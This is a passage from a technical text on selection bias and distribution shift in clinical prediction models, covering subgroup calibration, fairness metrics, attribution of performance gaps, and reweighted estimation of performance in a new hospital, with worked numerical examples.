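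Bareinboim applies the condition to an old dispute about oestrogen (X) and endometrial cancer (Y). Oestrogen can cause vaginal bleeding (W), and women who notice bleeding are more likely to see a doctor. Women on oestrogen were therefore overrepresented in the data, and researchers suspected that the association with cancer was exaggerated. The graph has the arrows X → Y, X → W → S and Y → S. Given cancer and bleeding, selection is independent of oestrogen use, and given oestrogen use, bleeding is independent of cancer. These two independences satisfy the condition, so the odds ratio among the recorded women with bleeding equals the odds ratio in the population, without averaging over women with and without bleeding.

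This answer depends on there being no arrow from cancer to bleeding. If the cancer also causes bleeding, which is one of its usual symptoms, W is no longer independent of Y given X. Bareinboim gives a graph like this, where X and Y both affect W and only W affects selection. In that graph, the odds ratio is recoverable among people with the same value of W but not in the whole population. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *A Simple Criterion for Controlling Selection Bias*, later found a quicker test for whether an odds ratio is recoverable, which runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

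A predictor must output risks, and an odds ratio alone does not determine them. In the covariate-shift example, risks of 0.1 and 0.6 give an odds ratio of 13.5, but so do risks of 0.01 and 0.12. In a logistic regression, selection on Y alone adds the logarithm of k to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The predicted risks are therefore at the wrong level, but the model still ranks patients correctly, and its AUROC is the same in the selected records as in the population.

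### Which causes of selection do the damage

Pfohl and colleagues consider every combination of X, A and Y as direct causes of selection, for each of their six types of shift between subgroups. They start from a predictor that is Bayes-optimal in the selected data and ask what is guaranteed when it is used on everyone. The table summarizes their results for calibration within each subgroup and for sufficiency.

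| Selection depends on | Predictor uses X and A | Predictor uses X only, covariate shift between groups | Predictor uses X only, any other shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A or both | Subgroup calibration and sufficiency | Subgroup calibration and sufficiency | Neither |
| Y alone | Sufficiency only | Sufficiency only | Neither |
| Y together with X, A or both | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In the first row, the inputs separate S from Y as long as the predictor uses A or the groups differ only by covariate shift. Otherwise, the predictor averages over groups with different risks, and selection can change the proportions of those groups. In the hospital example with outcome shift, the risk with a raised marker is 0.6 at hospital a and 0.8 at b. If the hospitals are the same size, a predictor that uses only the marker should return 0.7. If the data include all of a's patients but only a quarter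 of b's, it returns 0.64. A predictor that also uses the hospital returns 0.6 and 0.8 in both cases.

When selection depends on Y alone, k is the same for everyone. The recorded risk is then the same increasing function of the true risk in both groups, so two patients with the same score have the same true risk, even if they belong to different groups. The scores are miscalibrated in the same way for both groups.

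When selection depends on both Y and something else, k varies between people, and patients with different true risks can receive the same score. For example, if k is 3 for patients with a moderately raised marker and 2 for those with a very high one, a true risk of 0.5 in the first group and 0.6 in the second both produce a score of 0.75. The average true risk among patients who score 0.75 then depends on the proportion of each kind.

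"Neither" in the table means that the graph does not guarantee the property, though the property may still hold in a particular dataset. For example, if the predictor uses only a marker with two values and gives each value a different score, each score corresponds to one marker value. Under covariate shift, sufficiency then holds for every kind of selection in the table.

Pfohl and colleagues also consider separation, which they find is guaranteed only under label shift, when the predictor uses X alone and selection does not depend on A. The condition on selection seems unnecessary, because under label shift X is independent of A given Y in the whole population, so any score computed from X is too, however the developers chose the training sample.

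To check the theoretical results on calibration, Pfohl and colleagues simulated a complex shift under three selection rules, based on X, on Y, or on both Y and A. They trained each predictor on 50,000 selected people and tested it on 20,000 people from the full population. The calibration curves matched the theory. However, their formula for selection on X gives negative probabilities for extreme values, so presumably none of the people with those values, about 16% of the simulated population, were selected.

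### Selection on the outcome in the hospital example

Two of the simulated selection rules can also be applied to the covariate-shift example, where the true risk at both hospitals is 0.1 without a raised marker and 0.6 with one. Under the first rule, the records include 80% of patients with the complication and 40% of the others. Under the second, they include 80% of patients without the complication at both hospitals, but only 50% of patients with it at hospital a and 25% at hospital b. The table shows the risks that a perfectly fitted predictor would learn from the records if it used both the marker and the hospital.

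| | True risk | First rule, a and b | Second rule, a | Second rule, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor k | 1 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| Risk if X = 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Risk if X = 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The first rule doubles the odds everywhere. With a raised marker, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, a risk of 0.75. Knowing the true prevalence at one hospital is enough to correct this. If a registry shows that 20% of hospital a's patients have the complication but a third of those in the records do, the recorded odds are 0.5 instead of 0.25. The analyst can infer that k is 2 and halve the odds of every prediction at both hospitals.

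Under the second rule, scores of 0.48 at a and 0.32 at b both correspond to a true risk of 0.6. A correction based on a's prevalence would divide the odds by 0.625 at both hospitals, which would be right for a but would raise b's score only from 0.32 to 0.43. The analyst needs a separate prevalence for each hospital. In the records, 13.5% of a's patients and 17.2% of b's have the complication. Comparing these figures with the true prevalences of 20% and 40% gives both values of k.

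If the analyst knew that the hospitals differed only by covariate shift, they would do better to leave the hospital out of the inputs. With hospitals of equal size, a predictor that uses only the marker would learn risks of 0.05 and 0.37 from the pooled records. Both are much too low, but each is too low by the same amount at a and b. In the records, however, the risk for the same marker value differs between the two hospitals. Adding the hospital therefore improves predictions on held-out records, which would suggest including it.

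If selection depended on both the marker and the complication, each marker value would have its own k. The analyst would then need the prevalence of the complication at each marker value, which is what the predictor is supposed to estimate.

### Tests that doctors order for only some patients

Selection can also occur within a hospital's own records when a predictor needs a test that doctors order for only some patients. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) gives the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts whether chronic kidney disease will lead to kidney failure. One version uses age, sex and a routine measure of kidney function. Another adds the level of albumin in the urine, which doctors often measure only when they have a reason to. In practice, the second version is limited to patients who have had this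 test, and their risks may not be typical.

Delord compares a restricted model, which uses the routine inputs X, with an extended model, which also uses the test result. Call the result L, and let S = 1 when a patient has had the test. The graph has an unobserved disease process that affects X, L, the outcome Y and other signs of illness, W. Doctors may order the test because of X or because of W, which gives two routes to selection:

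- **Internal route:** disease → X → S. The restricted model uses X, which blocks this route. However strongly X influences who gets the test, the risk at each value of X is the same for tested patients as for everyone.
- **External route:** disease → W → S. X does not block the path S ← W ← disease → Y. Among patients with the same X, those who have had the test tend to be sicker.

Adding L to the model blocks the external route only if X and L together capture everything relevant about the disease. They usually capture only part of it, so the extended model is also wrong for untested patients.

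### Why imputation passes the error on

Delord splits the error of a restricted model fitted to tested patients, P(Y | X, S = 1) − P(Y | X), into three parts:

- **Explained:** Σ_l P(Y | X, l) · [P(l | X, S = 1) − P(l | X)]. Tested patients have different test results.
- **Residual:** Σ_l [P(Y | X, l, S = 1) − P(Y | X, l)] · P(l | X). Tested patients have a different risk even with the same result.
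- **Interaction:** Σ_l [P(Y | X, l, S = 1) − P(Y | X, l)] · [P(l | X, S = 1) − P(l | X)]. This is zero if the difference in risk is the same for every test result.

In a hypothetical group of patients with the same X, half have had the lactate test. Lactate is high in 50% of the tested patients but would be high in 30% of all patients. In the whole group, the risk of death is 0.30 with high lactate and 0.10 with low lactate. Among tested patients, the risks are 0.34 and 0.14. The overall risk is therefore 0.24 for tested patients and 0.16 for everyone, so applying the tested patients' risk to the whole group overstates it by 8 percentage points. The explained part of this error is (0.5 − 0.3) × (0.30 − 0.10), or 4 points. The residual part is also 4 points, and the interaction is zero.

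A common way to use the extended model on untested patients is to impute the missing result from the results of tested patients with the same X. In the example, half of the untested patients would then receive a high value, and the extended model would give untested patients an average risk of 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.24. Their true risk is 0.08, so the error is 16 percentage points for them, or 8 points averaged over everyone, the same as with the restricted model. The errors match because averaging the extended model's predictions over the results of tested patients with the same X gives P(Y | X, S = 1), which is the restricted model's prediction. Imputation from X therefore adds no information about untested patients, and it makes the error harder to notice because every patient now appears to have a test result.

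One way out is to include the other signs W in the imputation. Delord objects that this amounts to developing a new model, which needs its own validation and has the same problem if doctors record W selectively. But if the hospital records W for everyone, and W includes everything outside X that led doctors to order the test, the results of Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl are more encouraging. S is then independent of Y and L given X and W, so

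P(y, l | x) = Σ_w P(y, l | x, w, S = 1) · P(w | x),

and the extended model is recoverable for the whole population. In practice, doctors also respond to things that nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks.

### Diagnostic tests and the blood-lactate results

Delord proposes four checks for routine records in which the outcome is known for untested patients too:

1. Regress S on X. An association shows that X influences who gets the test, which is harmless by itself.
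2. Add W to that regression. If W still matters, the external route is open.
3. Among tested patients, check whether L improves the prediction of Y beyond X.
4. Fit the restricted model to tested patients, apply it to untested ones, and compare the mean predicted risk with the share who had the outcome.

The fourth check measures the error directly. It also measures the imputation error, which analysts otherwise could not observe.

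Delord first tried these checks on simulated data, with 1,000 samples of 2,000 patients per scenario. With a yes-or-no outcome, the internal route alone produced an average error of less than 0.1 percentage points in untested patients, while the external route alone produced about 5.2 points. The extended model removed about half of this error when the test result reflected the disease, and none when the result was uninformative. The imputation error matched the restricted model's error to within 0.03 points. Filling in the average result for patients with the same X, a common shortcut, changed the predictions by a further 0.7 to 0.8 points when the result was informative, even without any selection.

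The real data came from 11,362 intensive care stays, each lasting at least 48 hours. Doctors measure blood lactate when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation, and they did so within the first day in 50.6% of these stays. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% with a lactate measurement and 10.3% without. The restricted model used age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, level of consciousness and four routine blood tests. For W, Delord used mechanical ventilation and arterial blood sampling, both much more common among patients with a lactate measurement. Both routes were open. Lactate also helped predict death after accounting for the routine inputs.

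Delord's restricted model predicted 12.3% mortality for the patients without a lactate measurement, and the actual figure was 10.3%. The error was 1.95 percentage points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). Imputing lactate gave an error of 2.00 points. The routine inputs therefore accounted for about 6 of the 8 points by which mortality differed between the two groups, but the predictions for patients without the test were still about a fifth too high.

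Some of the remaining error may come from poor fit rather than the external route. The median lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 means fully conscious, was 6 among patients tested for lactate and 13 among those not tested. A logistic regression fitted to the tested patients therefore has to extrapolate somewhat to the untested ones, and the fourth check cannot separate extrapolation error from selection error. Fitting a more flexible model to the tested patients would show how much the estimate depends on the extrapolation.

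Delord recommends recalibrating the predictions separately for tested and untested patients, because a single correction cannot fix errors that differ between the two groups. Hospitals a and b needed separate corrections for the same reason. The 1.95 points are an average, and Delord does not settle whether the error is larger for high-risk patients, whose treatment may depend on the prediction.

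## Explaining performance gaps between subgroups

Developers often check a predictor for fairness by measuring its performance separately in each subgroup, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation. Pfohl and colleagues argue that worse performance for one group is unreliable evidence of unfairness, although many people rely on it. Groups usually differ in their distributions of X and Y, and even the best possible predictor then performs better for some groups than for others.

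### Correct risks, unequal performance

Suppose a predictor returns the true risks from the covariate-shift example, 0.1 without a raised marker and 0.6 with one, and an alarm goes off when the predicted risk is above 0.5.

| | Hospital a | Hospital b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.6 | 0.6 |
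| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The predictor looks worse at hospital b when judged by accuracy or specificity, but worse at hospital a when judged by sensitivity, because the alarm misses 40% of complications there. The last two rows show no gap. The predictor gives every patient the correct risk, and the gaps exist only because a raised marker is three times as common at b as at a.

Closing the gap in sensitivity would do harm. To detect 90% of complications at a, the alarm would have to go off for three quarters of the patients without a raised marker, whose risk is only 0.1. Accuracy at a would fall from 0.84 to 0.36. Ignoring a third of the raised markers at b would also close the gap, but it would miss another 12 complications per 100 patients there.

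If the score R and the outcome Y have the same joint distribution in each group, written {R, Y} ⊥ A, any metric that depends only on R and Y is equal across groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that none of their six types of shift guarantees this condition, even for a Bayes-optimal predictor. A particular metric may still happen to be equal across groups, as the AUROC is here.

### Why sufficiency and separation come apart

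The predictor in the table satisfies sufficiency, because a score of 0.6 means a 60% risk at either hospital. It violates separation, because 60% of the patients with a complication at a have the high score, compared with 90% at b. Bayes' rule shows why the two properties conflict. Within each group,

odds of Y at score r = [P(r | Y=1) / P(r | Y=0)] × overall odds of Y.

Separation makes the ratio in brackets the same in both groups, and sufficiency does the same for the left-hand side. Both can hold only if the outcome is equally common in the two groups or every score determines the outcome.

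Without selection, the guarantees are the same as when selection depends on X alone. A Bayes-optimal predictor satisfies sufficiency if it uses A or if the groups differ only by covariate shift. Under label shift, any predictor that uses only X satisfies separation, even if it is not Bayes-optimal.

Label shift therefore forces a choice between equal error rates and scores that correspond to the same risk in every subgroup. In the earlier label-shift example, 60% of patients with the complication and 10% of the others have a raised marker at both hospitals, but the complication is twice as common at b. If the hospitals are the same size, the best predictor that uses only the marker returns 0.16 or 0.72. Any alarm threshold gives both hospitals the same sensitivity and specificity, but a score of 0.72 corresponds to a risk of 0.6 at a and 0.8 at b.

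Adding the hospital as an input corrects the scores, which become 0.1 and 0.6 at hospital a, and 0.23 and 0.8 at hospital b. But an alarm threshold of 0.2 would now flag every patient at b, so the sensitivity would be 1 at b and 0.6 at a.

### Which variable accounts for the gap

A performance gap between groups may disappear when we compare patients who are alike in some respect. Let V be a control variable, and suppose that {R, Y} ⊥ A | V. Then the predictor performs equally well in every group among people with the same V. Any overall gap must come from differences in the distribution of V between groups, and Pfohl and colleagues say that V explains the gap. They consider the covariates, the outcome and the risk score as candidates for V. The table shows which of these are sure to explain the gap for a Bayes-optimal predictor.

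| Shift between groups | Predictor uses X only | Predictor uses X and A |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X or R | X or R |
| Label shift | Y | R |
| Any other shift | none | R |

Under covariate shift, people with the same X have the same risk in every group, and a predictor that uses only X gives them the same score. Under label shift, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of X in every group, and therefore the same distribution of scores. Both results hold even if the predictor is inaccurate.

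The entries for R need a good predictor. If the predictor satisfies sufficiency, people with the same score have the same risk in every group. The performance gap may still arise because one group has more people with scores near 0.5, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict.

The "none" entries are cases where adding A should help. Without A, the predictor returns an average of the groups' risks. In the outcome-shift example, it returns 0.15 when the true risks are 0.1 for group a and 0.2 for group b, and 0.7 when they are 0.6 for a and 0.8 for b.

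Adding A can improve a predictor without changing its accuracy. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the pooled predictor and one that also uses the hospital both flag exactly the patients with a raised marker, so both have an accuracy of 0.78 at a and 0.80 at b. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predictor's score and the outcome, so lower is better. Adding A reduces it from 0.1555 to 0.15 at a and from 0.1655 to 0.16 at b.

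### Weighted evaluation, step by step

Pfohl and colleagues turn this analysis into a procedure that an evaluator can apply to any subgroup a:

1. Choose a control variable V.
2. Train a model to predict subgroup membership from V, which gives P(A = a | V) for each person.
3. Compute the metric over the whole population, weighting each person in proportion to P(A = a | V). Call the result M_a.
4. Compute the ordinary, unweighted metric in subgroup a, and subtract M_a from it. The difference is the statistic T_a.

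The weights work because P(v) · P(A = a | v) is proportional to P(v | A = a). The weighted population therefore has the subgroup's distribution of V but keeps the population's relationship between V, the score and the outcome.

Take hospital b under covariate shift, with V = X and hospitals of equal size. Overall, 60% of patients have no raised marker and 40% have one. The probability that a patient attends b is 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 1/3 without a raised marker and 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 3/4 with one. Multiplying the shares by these weights gives 0.2 and 0.3, which is b's own mix of 40% to 60%. The alarm is right for 90% of patients without a raised marker and 60% of those with one, so

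M_b = (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.72.

The accuracy at b is also 0.72, so T_b is 0, and the marker explains the whole gap. The same calculation for a gives 0.84 and a T_a of 0. Controlling for the wrong variable doesn't explain the gap. With V = Y, T_b is −0.063, slightly further from zero than the unadjusted difference of −0.06 between b and the whole population.

Testing whether T_a differs from zero tests the hypothesis that {R, Y} ⊥ A | V. If the predictor uses only X and V = X, this hypothesis reduces to Y ⊥ A | X, the independence that defines covariate shift. If V = R, the hypothesis is sufficiency, whatever inputs the predictor uses.

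A value of T_a far from zero is evidence against the hypothesis, but a value near zero only weakly supports it. The pooled predictor under outcome shift, again with V = X, shows why. The marker has the same distribution at both hospitals, so every weight is 1/2 and M is the overall accuracy of 0.79. T is therefore −0.01 for a and +0.01 for b, even though the predictor's risks are off by up to 0.1. The alarm is right more often at b than at a for patients with a raised marker (80% against 60%) and less often for the others (80% against 90%), and these differences nearly cancel.

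The evaluator would need about 6,500 patients from each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference in accuracy. Directly comparing the risks at each marker value would take only about 330 per hospital. A better metric also helps. If the metric is the average of Y − R, which shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, T is −0.07 for a and +0.07 for b.

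The size of a subgroup also affects its T, because its members are part of the population it is compared with. A group that makes up 90% of the population is compared mostly with itself, so its T tends to be small. Smaller groups are usually more informative.

### Simulations and census data

To check the theory, Pfohl and colleagues simulated all six types of shift, plus a complex shift in which the groups barely overlap. Each simulation had two groups and a single covariate, X. Under outcome shift, for example, the risk rose with X in one group and fell in the other. For each setting, they trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on 50,000 records and tested them on 20,000. They tried models using X alone, models using X and A, and a separate model for each group.

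The results mostly agreed with the theory. For models that used X alone, controlling for X removed the gap in log loss (a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions) only under covariate shift and in the setting with little overlap. Controlling for Y removed it only under label shift. Controlling for R removed it when the model satisfied sufficiency.

Adding A improved the log loss wherever the theory predicted it would, and it never lowered the AUROC. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so a developer who looked at only one of them might think adding A had made the model worse. Net benefit, which weighs detected cases against false alarms, improved along with the log loss.

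The census tasks described earlier are a harder test, because nobody knows the true graph. The income task covers adults with some earnings, and the insurance task covers people up to age 65 who earn less than $30,000. The outcomes are much more common in some groups than in others.

| Group | Income above $50,000 | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 30% |
| Asian | 45% | 29% |
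| Multiracial | 37% | 32% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| Other | 30% | 40% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 39% |

With differences this large, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both sufficiency and separation, so a well-fitted one should have different error rates for different groups. The earlier reweighted comparison, in which X explained more of the gaps in the income task, was an evaluation of this kind with V = X. Models without race and ethnicity violated sufficiency for nearly every group in the insurance task, but only for the "Other" group in the income task. The miscalibration appeared minor in both tasks.

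The "Other" group combines American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who make up less than 1% of the income data. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix the violation for this group, but training a separate model for it helped. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may fit the group poorly because the group is so small. If so, the problem is in how the model was fitted, and it would not show up in either of the two Bayes-optimal ideals. Pfohl and colleagues did not use the survey's weights, so the results may not represent California's population.

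### Comparing groups where they overlap

An evaluator could instead weight each subgroup to resemble the whole population, using weights of 1 / P(A = a | V). If only 1% of patients with a certain V attend hospital a, each patient in that 1% would count 100 times, and a few people could dominate the result. The weights of Pfohl and colleagues avoid this problem because they never exceed 1.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid it by weighting both groups to the shared distribution mentioned earlier, which they define as

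s(x) ∝ p_a(x) · p_b(x) / [p_a(x) + p_b(x)],

where p_a and p_b are the distributions of X in the two groups. For the two hospitals under covariate shift, 36% of the shared distribution has a raised marker, and the alarm's accuracy on it is 0.792 at both. The gap between 0.84 and 0.72 therefore comes entirely from the marker. Pfohl and colleagues repeated their simulations with this method and got broadly similar results.

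The method separates two kinds of difference in X, which may need different remedies. In one experiment, Cai and his co-authors trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under. Its accuracy in the general population was 66%, and the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to kinds of people who were rare in or absent from the training data. Collecting data on people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. In another experiment, the training data included some older people but too many young ones. This time, more of the loss came from people who were present in the training data but harder to predict, and reweighting the existing data raised the accuracy from 69% to 80%.

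A third model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y | X). The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The method did not identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst who didn't already know would have had to guess.

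### Attributing a gap to mechanisms

When both P(X) and P(Y | X) differ, a performance gap can be divided between them in more than one way. In the complex-shift example, the alarm's accuracy is 0.84 at a and 0.80 at b. The table shows four ways to divide the difference of −0.04.

| Method | Due to P(X) | Due to P(Y ∣ X) |
|---|---|---|
| Change P(X) first | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Change P(Y ∣ X) first | 0 | −0.04 |
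| Average over both orders | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Use the shared distribution | −0.048 | +0.008 |

All four are arithmetically correct, but they differ even on whether the change in P(Y | X) helped or hurt. The average in the third row is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Averaging removes the dependence on an arbitrary order, but the result doesn't describe any single change that could happen.

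Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply Shapley values to the mechanisms of a causal graph. They reweight the source data to estimate how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms changed from source to target, and repeat this for every combination of mechanisms. They then average each mechanism's contribution over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change. Using mechanisms keeps the list of causes short. As *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) explains, a change in a variable without parents spreads to other variables through mechanisms that stay the same, so comparing each variable's own distribution would flag many variables for a single change.

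The explanation for a performance gap depends on the direction of the arrows in the graph. In the label-shift example, the alarm's accuracy falls from 0.84 at a to 0.78 at b. If the complication causes the marker, the change in P(Y) accounts for the whole loss of 0.06. An analyst who drew X → Y would attribute 0.014 to P(X) and 0.046 to P(Y | X), and might look for a difference in care that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a linear model and conclude that the analyst must know the graph.

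Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied to hospitals in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, of which the method attributed 0.0108 to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the performance loss by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the 250 available records from the South, with or without the Midwestern data. The test shows that the method can detect a large, deliberate shift, but not that the amounts it attributed to other mechanisms were right.

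The estimates can also be noisy. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the same approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. When they tested a model against a different annotator's outlines, they attributed 7.4% ± 8.9% of performance change to annotation and 1.6% ± 7.1% to the images. When they moved to a different centre, they attributed 2.6% ± 5.8% to annotation and 6.5% ± 9.1% to the images. The averages point in the expected direction, but each is smaller than its spread. Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on synthetic data where the correct attribution is known.

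### Finding the affected group without a detailed graph

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, do without a detailed graph by asking yes-or-no questions. Their first test checks whether any sufficiently large subgroup loses more performance than the user will tolerate, because of either a covariate or an outcome shift. The user doesn't have to name the subgroup in advance. If the test finds one, a second test checks whether a change in just a few variables could account for the loss.

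They applied this to a model of hospital readmission whose accuracy fell by 6.1 points from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. In one subgroup, containing 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4 points. The second test flagged the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both types of shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the covariate-shift test no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup. In a selection diagram, this difference in extraction would have been an arrow from D into the recorded number of visits.

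The second test flags a variable unless the data rule it out as an explanation. With few records, the test can rule out very little, so it may flag variables that have nothing to do with the loss. Singh and colleagues therefore leave it to a human expert to check each flagged variable.

In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain a different quantity, the change in a model's average prediction. They use the splits of a decision tree to describe the change in the population as a set of factors. For a loan model, one factor might be the share of applicants with a job, and another the share of those with a job who earn less than $50,000. Shapley values then divide the change in the average prediction among these factors. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained part of the change averaged less than 6% for every type of model tested.

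This method doesn't need outcome data, but it can't detect a change in outcomes. Under outcome shift, the pooled predictor returns an average risk of 0.37 at both hospitals, although the true averages are 0.30 and 0.44, so there is no difference in average predictions to explain. An explanation of why one group receives higher scores is therefore not evidence that the scores are right.

### Bad predictors that pass

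A weighted evaluation shows whether V accounts for a gap, not whether the predictor is good. Suppose someone swaps the two scores in the covariate-shift example, so that patients without a raised marker get 0.6 and those with one get 0.1. Accuracy drops to 0.16 at a and 0.28 at b. Yet T is 0 for both hospitals, whether the evaluator controls for X or for R, because the predictor is equally wrong about similar patients at both.

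A calibration check would catch this mistake, but some poor predictors pass it. For example, a predictor could use the marker at hospital a but give every patient at b the hospital's average risk of 0.4. It would be calibrated at both hospitals and satisfy sufficiency, and controlling for R would give a T of 0. But it would never raise an alarm at b, so it would miss every complication there. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that models with severe fairness problems can satisfy sufficiency, and they leave separating poor fit from unavoidable error to future work. Meanwhile, a developer can train a flexible model on the subgroup's own data and see whether it does better. At b, such a model would raise the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72.

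Weighted evaluation also fails when X almost determines the subgroup, because controlling for X then explains every gap, whatever the true graph. In the simulation with little overlap, the two groups' averages of X were four standard deviations apart, so X alone identified a person's group about 98% of the time.

For example, suppose the risks are the same as in the complex-shift example, but 1% of patients at a and 99% at b have a raised marker. When the evaluator controls for X, nearly all the weight for b falls on b's own patients, and T_b is only 0.001, although the risk at b is higher for both marker values. The difference in risk is clearer on the shared distribution because half of it has a raised marker. The alarm's accuracy there is 0.75 at a and 0.80 at b. But if each hospital has 1,000 patients, half of each accuracy estimate depends on about ten patients. This problem can arise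 in medical imaging, where models can sometimes recognise a patient's race from the image.

### Gaps that reflect injustice

Even when X explains a gap completely, the difference in X may be unjust. Patients at b might have more raised markers because they live in more polluted areas or received worse care. Controlling for X treats these differences as given, so a predictor can pass the evaluation even if doctors use it in a way that worsens the disparity.

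Pfohl and colleagues reply that they assume a setting in which accurate prediction for every group serves the fairness goal. They consider this justified when people at higher risk benefit more from the intervention and there is enough of it for everyone who qualifies. In their view, fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects people, rather than being a property of the model itself. They accept that accurate models can still cause harm, and they leave open when it is right to control for differences in outcomes between populations.

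The reply is reasonable, but the user must still establish several things. Many hospital programmes have limited places, and the people at highest risk are sometimes too ill to benefit. The recorded outcome must also be accurate. If staff at hospital b recorded only half of all complications, a predictor that used the hospital as an input would learn risks of 0.05 and 0.3 there instead of 0.1 and 0.6. It would still appear calibrated and pass the test for sufficiency, because it would be judged against the same faulty records.

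Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting weighted evaluations alongside the ordinary figures for each group. In the covariate-shift example, a T_b of 0 means the marker accounts for the lower accuracy at b. In the ordinary figures, b's patients have twice as many complications as a's. A health service might be able to reduce those complications by finding out why so many of b's patients have a raised marker.

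## Estimating performance in the target before deployment

A hospital about to adopt a predictor usually has records of its own patients but no outcomes to check the predictions against. It can often still estimate the predictor's performance by combining these records with outcomes from the source population. With less information, it may only be able to put a bound on how bad the performance could be.

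### With covariates from the target

Let L(y, f(x)) be the loss when the predictor returns f(x) and the outcome is y. For the Brier score, the loss is (y − f(x))². The average loss in the target, summed over all x and y, is

Σ L(y, f(x)) · P_target(x) · P_target(y | x).

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both populations, so this equals

Σ w(x) · L(y, f(x)) · P_source(x, y),  where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

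The hospital can therefore average the losses in the source's records, weighting each record by w(x), as the research group in the sepsis example did for retraining. As before, every combination of covariates in the target must also be possible in the source. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) show in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* that the method gives the right loss even for a badly fitted model.

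Take the covariate-shift example, with a predictor that returns the true risks of 0.1 and 0.6. Going from hospital a to hospital b, the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for patients without a raised marker and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for patients with one. Their expected losses are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so

If the source population a and the target population b differ only in the shares of two covariate groups, a predictor's Brier score in b can be estimated by reweighting its results in a. Suppose the first group makes up 80% of a and has a Brier score of 0.09, while the second makes up 20% and has a score of 0.24. The overall score in a is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.120. If the first group is half as common in b as in a, and the second is three times as common, the weights are 0.5 and 3. The estimated score in b is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.24 = 0.180.

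The second figure is the true Brier score at b. Applying the same weights changes the accuracy from 0.84 to 0.72, the correct value. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable like the marker a "prediction error modifier" because the size of the error varies with it. If the error were the same at every marker value, a different mix of patients would not change the average error.

An analyst can't tabulate P(x) when there are many covariates, but can estimate w(x) with a classifier that tells source from target, like the one Schrouff and colleagues trained. This works because the odds that a record with covariates x comes from the target are proportional to w(x). The analyst can also regress the loss on X in the source and average the fitted values over the target's patients. Developers who choose between models by cross-validation should weight the validation losses by w(x) too, or they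 may pick the model that performs best in the source instead of the target.

The weights can also depend on variables that the predictor doesn't use, as *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) allows. In the outcome-shift example, frailty might explain the whole difference between the hospitals, with a quarter of patients frail at a and three quarters at b. The marker is equally common at both hospitals, so weighting by the marker alone leaves the Brier score at 0.150. If both hospitals record frailty, a weight of 3 for frail patients and 1/3 for the others gives the correct value, 0.182.

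### Poor overlap

Weighting costs precision because a few records may count for a great deal. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of records divided by the average squared weight. From a to b, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so 1,000 records provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) notes that the average squared weight equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

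The figure of 500 is a rule of thumb. For estimating accuracy, the equivalent number is closer to 420, because the patients with the largest weights also have the outcomes that are hardest to predict. In the earlier case of poor overlap, where 1% of patients at a and 99% at b have a raised marker, 1,000 records would be equivalent to about ten.

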